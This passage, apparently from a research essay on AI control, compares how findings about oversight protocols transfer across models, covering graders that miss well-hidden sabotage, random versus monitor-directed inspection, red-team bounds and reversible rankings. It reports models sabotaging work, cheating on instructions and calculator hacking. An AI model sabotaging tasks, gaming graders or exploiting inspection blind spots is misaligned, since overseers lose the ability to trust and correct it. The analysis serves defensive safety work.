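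The way Williams and colleagues check their forecasts is sensible for their purpose, but it is another weakness for this one. The same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release. If it can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, it will report a rate of zero both times, and the forecast will look perfect. Someone eventually noticed calculator hacking and described it to the grader, but no one could do that for sabotage that a model hid well.

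Simulated deployment is much better suited to the half of the game in which the model is honest. A company could run a proposed protocol on replayed work and measure how many false alarms it raises, how much honest work an editor destroys, and how often samples of the same task disagree. These events are common, nobody is trying to hide them, and the company can check most of the forecasts within days of release. The company would still need a red team to estimate the protocol's safety.

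### Findings that travel well and findings that don't

Results that follow from the rules of the game carry over best. Randomly inspecting 20 of 1,000 changes has the same safety value, 0.02, against any untrusted model that makes one harmful change, however capable the model is, as long as the inspectors recognise the sabotage and the model can't see which changes were selected. The 60 percent catch rate of monitor-directed inspections is much higher, but it was measured with one monitor on one set of attacks. A company with a new model has to either accept the low guarantee of random inspection or measure the catch rate of monitor-directed inspections again.

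Upper bounds on safety also usually carry over to more capable models. If a red team found an attack that beats a protocol 20 percent of the time, a more capable model can probably carry out the same attack, so the safety value for that model is at most about 0.80 in the same setting. A weak model's failure to find an attack doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail.

The direction of an effect is the next most likely result to carry over, but how likely depends on how it was established. More knowledge can't hurt a red team that plays its best response, whatever the model or task. A direction known only from observation is less certain. Stricter instructions reduced cheating on average but increased it in four of 22 models. Even OpenAI's simulation predicted the wrong direction for about one in six of the larger changes.

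Point estimates carry over poorly to new settings, as the 21-fold error shows, and close rankings can reverse even when the estimates are fairly accurate. Suppose one protocol lets through 10 percent of attacks and another 15 percent, and that moving to a new setting can raise or lower either figure by a factor of 1.75, the average error of OpenAI's forecasts. The first protocol might then let through 17.5 percent and the second 8.6 percent. If the original figures were 1 and 20 percent, the same errors would give 1.75 and 11.4 percent, and the first protocol would still be better. A company can do this calculation before it adopts a protocol, and if the ranking could reverse, it should retest both on its own model and tasks.
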